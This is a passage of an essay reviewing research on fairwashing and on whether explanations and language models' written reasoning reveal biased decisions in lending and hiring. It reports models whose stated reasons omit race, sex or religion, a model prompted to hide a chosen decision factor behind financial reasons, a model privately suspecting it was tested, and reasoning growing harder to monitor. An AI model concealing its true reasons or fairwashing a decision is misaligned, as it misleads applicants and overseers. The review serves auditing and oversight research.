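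This is good evidence that an auditor can catch this kind of deception, but detection was easy because the models relied on only one attribute. If a bank's model used many inputs and sex changed only 3% of its decisions, an explanation without sex could still predict about 97% of them. AXE also measures how well the attributes in an explanation predict the model's decisions, and an attribute can predict decisions without being used to make them. For the bank that looks only at postcodes, an explanation that named the applicant's group would score 0.80, even though the bank never considers group. To check for the use of race or sex, an auditor also needs the model's decisions about real people and each person's race or sex. With that information, she could have exposed the models in the experiment just by comparing how they treated each group.

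Other tests apply when the provider offers a simple imitation of its model as the explanation. A difference between the two is not proof of dishonesty, because an honest imitation can also flatter the model. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, show why. Let T be the share of the model's approvals that the imitation also approves, and F the share of its refusals that the imitation wrongly approves. If T and F are the same for men and women, then

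gap in the imitation = gap in the model × (T − F)

The gap shrinks because T − F is below 1 for any imperfect imitation. If a bank approves 60% of men and 42% of women, and the imitation has T = 0.95 and F = 0.05, the gap falls from 18 points to 16.2 without anyone intending it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the survey mentioned earlier, has broader reasons for treating fairwashing as a structural risk of all post-hoc explanations rather than an occasional attack.

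Deliberate fairwashing produces a different pattern. To make this bank appear to approve 54% of women, with the figure for men unchanged, the imitation must approve more than a fifth of the women whom the model refused, with no similar change for men. Shamsabadi and colleagues designed a test to detect this imbalance. The auditor can run it without access to the original model, using the imitation, the files of the people who complained and the decisions they received. In experiments on three datasets, the imbalance was much larger for misleading imitations than for honest ones.

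A provider who knows about the test can try to pass it. Shamsabadi and colleagues found that imitations built to evade it still showed gaps of more than 10 percentage points between groups. This limits the deception, but a bank with a true gap of 18 points might still benefit from reporting 11. An honest provider could also be falsely accused, since Balagopalan and colleagues found that honest imitations can be less faithful for one group than another.

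Testing a misleading explanation on new cases may not expose it. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that misleading explanations written for one group of complainants also work for people outside it and carry over to other models. They propose measuring how much the apparent unfairness varies among high-fidelity explanations. If such explanations of one model showed gaps anywhere from 4 to 17 points, an auditor would have reason not to put much weight on a single explanation that showed 5.

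### Would a real provider do this?

The demonstrations come from researchers who set out to mislead, so they cannot be used to estimate how often providers mislead people. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and what users saw during the 2024 European Parliament elections, and similar inconsistencies in Meta's advertising system. These cases show that an official channel can differ from the service people use, but they do not concern explanations of decisions, and a discrepancy can have innocent causes. A shortage of exposed cases is also weak evidence that misleading explanations are rare, because explanation letters alone would rarely expose one.

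Selection can also mislead without anyone intending it to. If a bank sensibly gives refused applicants only advice they can follow, its letters will leave out the model's reliance on sex, even if nobody at the bank knows about that reliance.

Discrimination is illegal, and a bank caught disguising it would be in worse trouble than one that had failed to notice it. This probably deters outright fabrication, which involves engineers, records and potential whistleblowers. Huang and Hooker warn executives that reassuring plots offer limited protection if the real outcomes turn out to be biased. But liability deters only people who expect to be caught, and it gives a bank that already has an unfair model a stronger reason to keep quiet about it. It is also hard to see what a bank has done wrong by sending one true counterfactual out of a hundred when, as Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues complain,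 the rules do not say what a valid explanation is.

Better methods can help with part of the problem. Experiments by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP show that some methods are harder to mislead than others, and tests such as AXE may catch many crude attempts. But these methods and tests don't determine which of several accurate explanations a provider should give.

An interpretable model is a more thorough remedy, because a provider that publishes its whole rule has no separate explanation to choose. If the rule deducts 10 points from women, everyone can see it. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties' interests conflict. The provider would still choose which of several equally accurate rules to publish, and a rule about unbroken employment would look just as innocent in a published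 scorecard as in a refusal letter.

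## Do people who read explanations notice unfair decisions?

People usually object when an explanation openly says that sex or race counted against someone. They are much worse at noticing bias that works through a proxy, and they don't reliably correct the biases they do notice. The argument's fourth premise, that a reader recognises the problem, therefore holds mainly when the explanation states the bias openly.

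Experiments on readers measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Suppose a loan officer reviews the refusals that a model recommends. The outcomes are whether she thinks the model is fair, whether she is right, and whether she approves men and women more or less equally than the model would have. An explanation can change any one of these without changing the others, so if it makes her more comfortable with the model, that doesn't show that the model is fair.

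### Feeling that a decision is fair

Explanations affect how fair a decision seems. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), 209 people judged a hiring decision involving an AI system. Some read an openly discriminatory explanation, some read one that cited the applicant's experience, and some got no explanation. People who read the discriminatory explanation rated the decision as much more unfair than the other two groups did. Which explanation people got, if any, accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings, a large effect.

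This is the most favourable case for the premise, but real employers rarely present it. The paper notes that an employer would avoid giving that explanation for fear of prosecution. A reader who sees "experience" instead can only judge whether experience sounds like a proper reason.

The kind of explanation also affects whether people notice unfair decisions. *Explaining Models* (2019) compared local explanations, which cover a single case, with global explanations, which cover the whole model. With local explanations, people's fairness ratings differed more between cases affected by the model's disparate impact and cases that weren't. The difference was biggest when the explanation showed how changing the inputs would change the prediction. This fits the earlier suggestion to ask providers specific questions.

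An explanation can also make people feel fairly treated simply because they received one. Deck and colleagues call this informational fairness and distinguish it from the fairness of the outcome and of the procedure. A courteous, detailed refusal letter may improve an applicant's opinion of a bank that discriminates against women. Misleading explanations can exploit this trust. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that explanations omitting race and gender led law students to trust a bail model that used both.

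### Telling a biased model from a fair one

To test whether readers judge correctly, researchers need models whose bias they already know. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, trained three face-recognition models on artificial images. The fair model's training data was balanced. In the training data for the two biased models, faces of one skin tone, either light or dark, appeared only from the front. Forty people compared the models in 32 trials each, using heat maps as explanations.

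People choosing between the fair model and one with only frontal images of dark-skinned faces chose the fair model 52.8% of the time, close to guessing. When the other model had only frontal images of light-skinned faces, they chose that biased model 58.1% of the time. Their confidence was not related to which model was fair.

The study was small, and a heat map is a poor way to show that a model's training data included no side views of certain faces. Banks also don't use heat maps to explain loan decisions. Still, the second result is worrying because the explanations seem to have led people towards the wrong model.

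*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, closer to the case of the refused loan. The researchers asked 350 people in the United States to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. Each person saw ten applicants, with a model's prediction for each, and then ten more. Most of the details came from real loans, but the researchers added either the applicant's gender or the university they had attended. Some of the universities were women's colleges, so university was a proxy for gender.

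The researchers deliberately made the model biased. In each set of ten applicants, it predicted that three of the five men would repay but only two of the five women, a selection-rate ratio of 0.67. Some participants also saw a bar chart showing how much each input counted for or against the applicant.

People who saw the chart were more likely to call the model unfair than people who saw only its predictions when the model used gender, but the chart made no significant difference to how fair people thought the model was when it used university. The chart accurately showed that a women's college had counted against an applicant, but readers had to work out for themselves that this put women at a disadvantage. People who generally trusted AI were more likely to think the model fair when the bias worked through university, but not when it worked through gender.

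Some readers supplied an innocent reason for what the chart showed. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". A refused applicant who reads "length of employment" in an explanation could easily supply an innocent reason too.

### Noticing a bias and correcting it

Goyal and colleagues also compared how often people predicted repayment for men and for women, treating a prediction of repayment as an approval. People who saw the explanation charts approved fewer women, while their approvals of men did not change significantly. This happened whether the bias worked through gender or university. In the gender version, people who saw the charts were therefore more likely both to call the model unfair and to follow its predictions.

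After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, which fails the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were associated with women. The table shows the effects of explanations on people's views and decisions, and the effects of then disclosing the bias to people who had explanations.

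| | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone: did people see the model as less fair? | Yes | No significant change |
| Explanations alone: did they approve men and women more equally? | No, less equally | No, less equally |
| Bias then disclosed: did they see the model as less fair? | No significant change | Yes |
| Bias then disclosed: did they approve men and women more equally? | No significant change | Yes |

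People who had both explanations and disclosure did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither, although the last column makes the combination look successful. The disclosure seems mostly to have undone the harm that the explanations caused. The disclosure also always came between the first and second sets of applicants, so practice may account for some of the change.

People could equalise the approval rates in a set of ten by approving one more woman, so they did not have to reject the model entirely. Some trusted it even after learning about the bias. One participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others noticed the bias but gave a neutral answer, which the researchers counted as agreement with the model.

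Explanations alone did raise accuracy, but agreeing with the model's unfavorable predictions about women tended to count as accurate. This is because the researchers had assigned genders so that 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time, and they estimated accuracy on that basis. The same design makes equal approval rates a debatable standard, since anyone who cares only about repayment could defend some difference between the groups.

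An earlier experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) on bids for rental housing, which Goyal and colleagues summarise, also found that explanations led people to make less fair decisions. Their decisions remained less fair after they stopped seeing the model's predictions and explanations. If that holds more widely, a biased model with persuasive explanations could influence a loan officer's decisions even after the bank stops using the model.

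### Reacting to the words on the page

Overriding a model more often helps only if people override its wrong recommendations. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* by asking people to predict someone's occupation from a short biography. Participants received a model's recommendation and an explanation of which features had influenced it.

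Gallaga's University of Texas article *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the model when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted words relevant to the job. These people suspected gender bias, but their overrides were no more accurate than the others.

Suppose the model labels a woman a teacher and the explanation highlights the word "she". A suspicious reader may change the label to professor. This corrects a stereotyped error if the woman is a professor but introduces a new error if she is a teacher, and the reader can't tell from the highlighted word which she is.

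If the woman is a professor and the explanation highlights "students" and "classes" instead, the reader may accept the wrong label "teacher" because these words look relevant. Schoeffer and colleagues also found that when explanations seemed relevant to the task, people relied on the model in ways that reinforced errors matching stereotypes. They conclude that explanations of this kind do not reliably make outcomes fairer.

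The experiment shows why the three outcomes need separate measures. The explanations changed how fair people thought the model was, and those perceptions were related to whether people followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not help people tell good recommendations from bad ones. A provider could therefore influence how often people override its model by choosing which inputs the explanation highlights, even without more elaborate fairwashing.

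### Clinicians and a biased model

Most of these participants were not experts, and professionals might do better. The best evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

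The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without help, and then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the X-rays. For the model biased by age, the heat maps highlighted signs such as low bone density, which is common in old people but irrelevant to pneumonia.

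Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with each kind of model.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Explanations may therefore have helped a fair amount, made no difference, or done slight harm. Even a 7.2-point gain would leave much of the 11.3-point loss in place.

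The clinicians had a harder task than the students in the husky experiment, who only had to notice the snow. A highlighted bone shows which part of the image the model used, but the reader has to infer that the model was using bone density to estimate the patient's age. Malcom and Smith quote Jabbour as saying that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Each clinician also saw only three patients with a biased model, which gave them little chance to spot a pattern.

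The study measured diagnostic accuracy. It did not test whether clinicians recognised the bias, or compare errors between old and young patients. It still matters for the fourth premise because it used trained readers, a realistic task and a bias based on a protected attribute, and the readers did not recover most of the accuracy they had lost.

Explanations may add little for professionals even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. Adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias in their methods, so the evidence on clinicians is generally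 weak.

### A more favourable result from 2026

The most hopeful recent result comes from Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They showed people a chart of how biased the model was between ethnic groups, which groups the bias favored, and which inputs contributed to it, instead of explaining why the model made a recommendation. The chart gave people the comparison between groups that readers of ordinary explanations have to make themselves.

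Their 48 non-expert participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from altered COMPAS records. Each participant made decisions without help, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus the chart. The researchers then measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, and between men and women. These gaps were much smaller with the chart than without help, and the researchers conclude that the chart made people fairer.

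However, each person made only 8 decisions without help, compared with 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and smaller samples tend to produce bigger gaps by chance. Suppose someone treats both groups alike and is right 60% of the time, about as often as the participants were. Their accuracy for the two groups will differ by about 27 points on average with four decisions per group, and by about 14 points with 16 per group.

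| | Decisions per person | Reported gap by race | Reported gap by sex | Gap expected by luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| AI recommendations | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| Recommendations and charts | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant problem from the unequal numbers of decisions. But none of the reported accuracy gaps is bigger than chance alone would produce, so the fall from one row to the next is not good evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers would settle the matter and be fairly inexpensive.

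The recommendations and charts were also simulated, and the charts used random numbers, so there was no real bias to discover. Participants had watched a video explaining how to read the charts, but when the researchers asked what the charts showed, they identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. A bank's customers would probably find such a chart at least as hard to read.

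### Who is reading, and what can they risk?

Nearly all these experiments test people who make decisions with a model's help. A refused applicant has a stronger motive to look for bias, but she usually sees only her own letter. The participants who worked with the biased loan model saw ten applicants at a time, so they could compare them.

Volunteers in an experiment can also override a model without consequences, but a judge or loan officer may not feel so free. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, an author's summary of a paper on COMPAS, argues that if things go wrong, a judge who followed a high-risk score has a scientific-looking justification, while one who departed from it will be blamed personally. It adds that an explanation such as "prior arrests" makes the score easier to follow by giving the judge a convenient reason to cite. This is an argument about incentives, not an experimental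 finding, but if it is right, people at work will correct fewer biased recommendations than the volunteers did.

### Can better explanations help readers?

Readers may fail to notice unfair decisions because researchers design explanations for other researchers. Martens and colleagues argue that a good explanation has to suit the recipient, her purpose and the context. Their example of a bad one is a SHAP explanation of refused credit sent to someone with no technical training. Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards in 2026 as a detailed attempt to do better.

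A card is an ordinary explanation with instructions for interpreting it. The sample card for a refused loan includes the advice and the condition about checking accounts mentioned earlier. It also says that saving more than 100 marks would also work, and that the applicant's housing and other loans make no difference. It warns that other changes, such as a new job or another dependant, might alter the result, and describes similar applicants who would get the same decision and advice.

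These statements address the two assumptions in the earlier savings example, that doing more than the advice requires will also work and that the advice will still work if other things change. They also address the assumption that similar people will get the same decision and advice.

To check whether the advice survives other changes, the provider looks for a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each input, on either side of the suggested file, such that

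f(x) ≥ t for every file x with l < x < u

Here f(x) is the model's score and t is the pass mark, so the formula means that any file within the limits gets the loan. If the limits are very narrow, the reader can see from the card that the advice is fragile. Stating the limits also makes the explanation informative in the strict sense discussed earlier, because the reader can rule out models that refuse anyone within them.

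Günther and colleagues designed a second card for a doctor who uses SHAP to understand a prediction of heart disease. Suppose a patient is 43, and the SHAP value of his age is −0.22, meaning that his age lowers his predicted risk. If older patients have higher SHAP values for age, the doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. That can be false. In one example, the SHAP values rise with age, but the patient's predicted risk falls when only his age increases, because the effects of other inputs also depend on age. The card plots the values for 50 similar patients and adds two lines that show how much the prediction could change as age varies. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to draw that conclusion from the plot.

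The cards make the provider, rather than the reader, responsible for stating an explanation's limits. That seems right because the provider has access to the model, though it still relies on the provider to be honest. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work, so we don't yet know whether the cards work in practice. They also concede that the SHAP card is more technical than the one for loans. The cards may make a system harder to use. In the parole experiment, participants gave the system a usability score of 75.8 out of 100 when they worked without help and 65.2 when they had the charts.

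The cards were not designed to detect discrimination either. They correct mistakes about how far an explanation applies, but a reader can understand those limits perfectly and still not know how the bank treats women. The loan card does contain a possible clue about age, which is a protected attribute. Its statement about similar applicants covers only people younger than 26.5, which should make a reader wonder how the model treats a 27-year-old, but the card doesn't include that information.

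A bank could add a line stating whether the decision would have been the same with a different sex on file. The sample card already shows that housing makes no difference, so this line would fit the format, and an applicant could understand it without knowing about SHAP. But it would not reveal a bias that works through a proxy such as unbroken employment. To reveal that, the card would also have to include approval rates for men and women.

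## Do language models state the reasons behind their decisions about people?

Language models do not reliably state the reasons behind their decisions about people. A bank or employer can now give an application to a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate new text, and ask for a decision with reasons. In experiments, such models have favoured some applicants for their sex, race or religion while their written reasons mentioned only income, experience and other ordinary considerations.

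### Why written reasons look like better evidence

A language model's stated reasoning is the set of reasons it writes out before or with its answer. Stated reasoning avoids some of the problems with feature attributions such as SHAP, which would give a refused applicant a number for length of employment and leave her to work out what it meant. A language model can write that she spent five years out of work and that this makes her future income uncertain. She can understand that sentence without training and dispute it. Stated reasoning can also cover things that are not columns in a data file, such as the tone of a letter or what a name suggests about someone's background.

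Stated reasoning can also affect the decision, unlike a SHAP table, which software computes afterwards. A language model produces text one piece at a time, using everything it has written so far to produce the next piece. If it writes the reasons first, they help determine the answer. For hard problems, it may need the written steps to get the answer right, much as most people need paper for long division.

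The reasons a language model writes are part of its output, not a record of its computation. The model calculates each word from long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it has read and written. A woman's name on an application changes these numbers even if the model never mentions her sex, and the numbers can influence both the reasons it gives and its final decision. Nothing in the process makes the model list everything that influenced the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can leave out such influences even when it needs its written reasoning to solve the task.

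### How to find a reason that the model left out

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for factors that change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its reasoning. Their software works in five steps.

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might sway a decision, such as sex or fluency in Spanish.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application that differ only in one factor, for example by changing "Neil" to "Neila".
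3. A third model checks the pairs, and the software drops a factor if too many of its pairs also differ in some other important way.
4. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning each time.
5. The software counts the decisions that flip, and checks how often the reasoning in those cases cited the factor.

The third step removed 42% of the suggested factors. One was résumé length. The researchers could not test whether models prefer long résumés, because the longer versions also listed more achievements.

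Some decisions will flip by chance, since the models' answers vary a little even when the file stays the same. Chance flips should go in both directions about equally often, so the researchers use McNemar's test to check whether the imbalance is too large to be luck. If b decisions favour only the female version and c favour only the male version, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose a model decides on 1,000 pairs and 100 decisions flip, 68 in favour of the woman and 32 in favour of the man. The statistic is 36²/100, or about 13, which chance alone would produce roughly three times in 10,000. The effect is 36 decisions in 1,000, or 3.6 percentage points. Because the software tests many factors, it divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of factors. With 80 factors, the threshold is about 0.06%, so a split of 68 to 32 is significant but a split of 65 to 35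 is not.

A factor counts as unmentioned if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. Calling a factor irrelevant counts as citing it, but repeating a detail from the application does not. Moving the threshold to 20% or 40% would reclassify few factors, because only about 8% of those that reached this check had citation rates in that range. More than half had rates above 50%.

### What seven models left out

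Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application on the stated grounds that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across the loan data, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped when the sentence about religion changed.

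A low citation rate can exaggerate how much a model leaves out. If a decision flipped by chance, religion played no part in it, so there was nothing to disclose. The same model's result for ethnicity is clearer. Over 1,490 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 approved the minority version 6.0 points more often. The reported significance level implies that about 150 decisions flipped, roughly 120 in favour of the minority version and 30 against it. Even if chance accounts for 30 flips in each direction, about 90 decisions depended on ethnicity. The model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the flipped cases (two or three of the 150).

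One of those cases involved a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model's response called the income implausible for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When the application described him as African American, the response called the same income strong and approved the loan. A refused applicant sees only one of these responses, and either would look reasonable on its own.

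The table shows the unmentioned influences that the researchers found. The ranges give the size of the effect in percentage points.

| Version the models favoured | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 5 models, 2.8 to 5.1 | 5 models, 1.5 to 2.8 | 3 models, 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Black or another ethnic minority | 5 models, 2.7 to 5.1 | 2 models, 2.0 to 6.0 | 4 models, 2.6 to 5.8 |
| Minority religion | none | 1 model, 3.7 | none |
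| English without errors | none | 3 models, 2.1 to 4.8 | none |
| Formal tone | none | 2 models, 3.3 to 4.4 | none |
| Fluent in Spanish | 1 model, 4.0 | none | none |

A third of these effects have published 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The published intervals are too wide because the method used to calculate them treats the two versions as if they came from unrelated groups of applicants. For the effect of religion, the published interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, but an interval that fits the paired test would run from about 2 to 5.

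The effects are small by the standards of the four-fifths rule. A bank that approved 50% of men and 53% of women would have a selection-rate ratio of 0.94, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8. The effects matter more as evidence of disparate treatment, since the two applicants in each pair are otherwise identical. The loan and admissions files were synthetic, and the hiring test used only one software engineering job, so the effects may differ in size in real decisions.

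A model suggested formal tone and Spanish fluency as possible factors, so nobody had to suspect them beforehand. This partly fulfils the hope of Doshi-Velez and Kim that people could find unfairness they had not thought to test for, although the paired decisions exposed these factors and the explanations did not. The preference for flawless English also complicates the idea that models favour minorities. Errors in English can be a proxy for national origin, so the same model might favour an applicant whose file states her ethnicity and mark down another for errors in her writing.

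### What the models did mention

Models cited most of the factors the researchers examined. Of the 1,926 combinations of factor, task and model, leaving aside xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the software excluded 1,554 because the model cited the factor too often, and it found unmentioned influences in 49. Many of the excluded factors may have had no effect, so 1,554 is not a count of honest disclosures. But some had large effects. In one hiring test, the model favoured candidates who lived near the job by 20 points, and it cited location in every case where location changed its decision. In another, good English raised the interview rate by 21.5 points, and the model cited it 79% of the time.

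An employer would willingly put either of those reasons in writing. The evidence is mixed on whether models disclose respectable reasons and hide embarrassing ones. In the loan test, for example, the other six models all cited religion too often for it to count as unmentioned.

Grok's explanations were the most candid of the seven models'. For one factor concerning race in admissions, 67.5% of its ordinary responses cited race, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1 and 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. One response stated that an applicant's probable minority background "adds diversity value", a reason an auditor could challenge. In loan decisions, Grok's responses sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The software counts that as a mention and drops the factor, even if the background affected the decision. The method may therefore miss cases where a model denies a real influence.

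Training a model to reason does not seem to make it more likely to state the factors that influence its decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared two models built from the same base, one of them trained to reason through problems. For each model, they found three factors that influenced loan decisions but went unmentioned. They contrast this with earlier research by Chua and Evans, who planted obvious hints in questions, such as a professor's opinion of the answer. Reasoning models acknowledged those hints 59% of the time, and ordinary models 7%. The findings may differ because a professor's opinion is easier to notice and report than a slight preference for women's names.

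A provider could also instruct a model to conceal its reasons. The researchers told Google's Gemma 3 27B to decide loans by a particular factor but write only about finances. They tested 20 factors in both directions, and the software detected the bias in all 40 tests. In 34 of them, it found that the model had mostly kept the bias out of its reasoning. In the other six, it classified the factor as mentioned. One paragraph of instructions was enough to produce this fairwashing, and a reader who had only the reasoning would probably have missed most of it.

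### Hiring with realistic instructions

Arcuschin and colleagues' experiments followed up a finding from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Earlier researchers had given models real résumés under different names, and found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all the bias. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this, then made the task more like real hiring by adding the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Sometimes they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

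The bias came back, although every prompt still told the model not to discriminate. Interview rates were up to 12 percentage points higher for Black candidates than for white candidates, and for women than for men. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11 when the prompt included a description of Meta, the owner of Facebook. That description praised diversity, so the researchers deleted the praise and retested three leading commercial models, but the gaps hardly changed.

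When the same three commercial models answered only yes or no, the details about Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also required the top 10%. Writing out reasons can therefore make decisions fairer, but an employer could not rely on it to do so.

Karvonen and Marks checked the models' reasoning for signs of the bias, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a consideration. They then examined Claude Sonnet 4 in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision on 63 résumés flipped when only the signal of race or gender changed, and it acknowledged neither in its reasoning on those résumés.

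Removing names from résumés would not solve the problem. When Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of a university's alumni network, models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a university can signal things other than race, but removing information about race from the models' activations also greatly reduced this gap.

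### Editing the model instead of instructing it

That edit relies on the discovery that a model's activations often represent a concept as a direction, like a line along which each text has a position. To find the direction for race, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference. They then moved every résumé to the midpoint between the two groups:

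v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u, and b is the midpoint. If texts about Black people average 3 along this direction and texts about white people average −1, the midpoint is 1, and every résumé gets a position of 1 whatever the candidate's name. The researchers did the same for gender, in every layer of the model.

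In four open models, whose internals anyone can download, the edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 point and always to below 2.5. Instructions had left gaps of up to 11 points in the same models. The edit slightly lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge, by between 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. The directions came from short invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés, which suggests that it would work in other settings.

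The edit leaves less to disclose, but it does not make a model's reasoning more honest. It is also a thorough form of fairness through unawareness and has the same limits. A rule about unbroken employment would still burden women, and the model could not correct for a test that underrates one group.

### Who gains and who loses?

Most of these biases favour women and Black candidates. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) found biases in the same direction in a much larger test, with 29 models and 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white candidates, but they selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability.

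In past experiments with matched applications, which Wang, Shen and Thaler use for comparison, human employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses, disabled candidates 41% fewer, and women 4% more. The models instead favored Black candidates, and they still penalized disabled candidates, but less than the employers did.

The researchers traced much of this to alignment, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and human preferences. They compared ten models before and after alignment. Their figures imply that the advantage for women rose from about 3% to 13%, the advantage for Black candidates from 2% to 10%, and the penalty for disabled candidates from 3% to 8%. The small effects before alignment don't show that those models were fair, because they barely responded to qualifications either. In the one model family with fully public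 training data, the alignment data contained less material advocating equality for disabled people than for women or racial minorities. This may explain why disabled candidates were penalized while the other groups were favored, but the evidence comes from a single family.

Which gender benefits can also depend on what the model is deciding. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 3%. Part of the gap came from wording, since the researchers had used words such as "decisive" for the men and "empathetic" for the women. With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that acted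 as a senior expert. An employer could therefore use a model that invites more women to interview but suggests paying them less, and an auditor who read only the reasons for the interview decisions would miss the difference in pay.

### Newer models and their internal activity

The seven models in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues are all at least about a year old, and those that Keita and colleagues tested are older still. The best evidence on newer models does not concern decisions about people. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do more of its thinking without writing it down is likely to leave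 more out of its stated reasoning. The change may be slight for résumé screening, since the older models could already decide without reasoning at all.

Some researchers are therefore trying to read the activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a language model. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two are trained to make the rebuilt activation close to the original, so the description has to preserve the information in the activation. Such descriptions revealed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. They can also show that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation.

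That would be a useful clue for a refused applicant, but not proof. A description that mentions a woman shows that the model's activation encodes her sex, which might also be true of a fair model. To find out whether her sex affected the decision, someone has to change that part of the activation and see whether the answer changes, as Karvonen and Marks did. The description is also a post-hoc explanation written by another model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, although they checked their main examples with other methods.

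Internal measurements may also show differences that don't affect decisions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction in three small open models that tracks how expert a user seems. In one of the models, users who called themselves white or Black scored higher than those who called themselves Hispanic or Asian, but the difficulty of the language in the model's answers hardly varied with race. When the researchers deliberately pushed activations along this direction towards "novice", the share of candidates that Gemma 2 9B would hire fell from 78% to 53%. This does not show that the differences between groups are large enough to keep anyone from being hired.

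Lindsey argues that it is becoming more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that inspect activations directly, because models' written reasoning may become less informative as they advance. But these tools require access to a model's internals, which the providers of most commercial models do not give outsiders. An applicant or journalist can more easily test whether a name affected a decision by submitting the same application under two names.

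## What does the law require an explanation to show?

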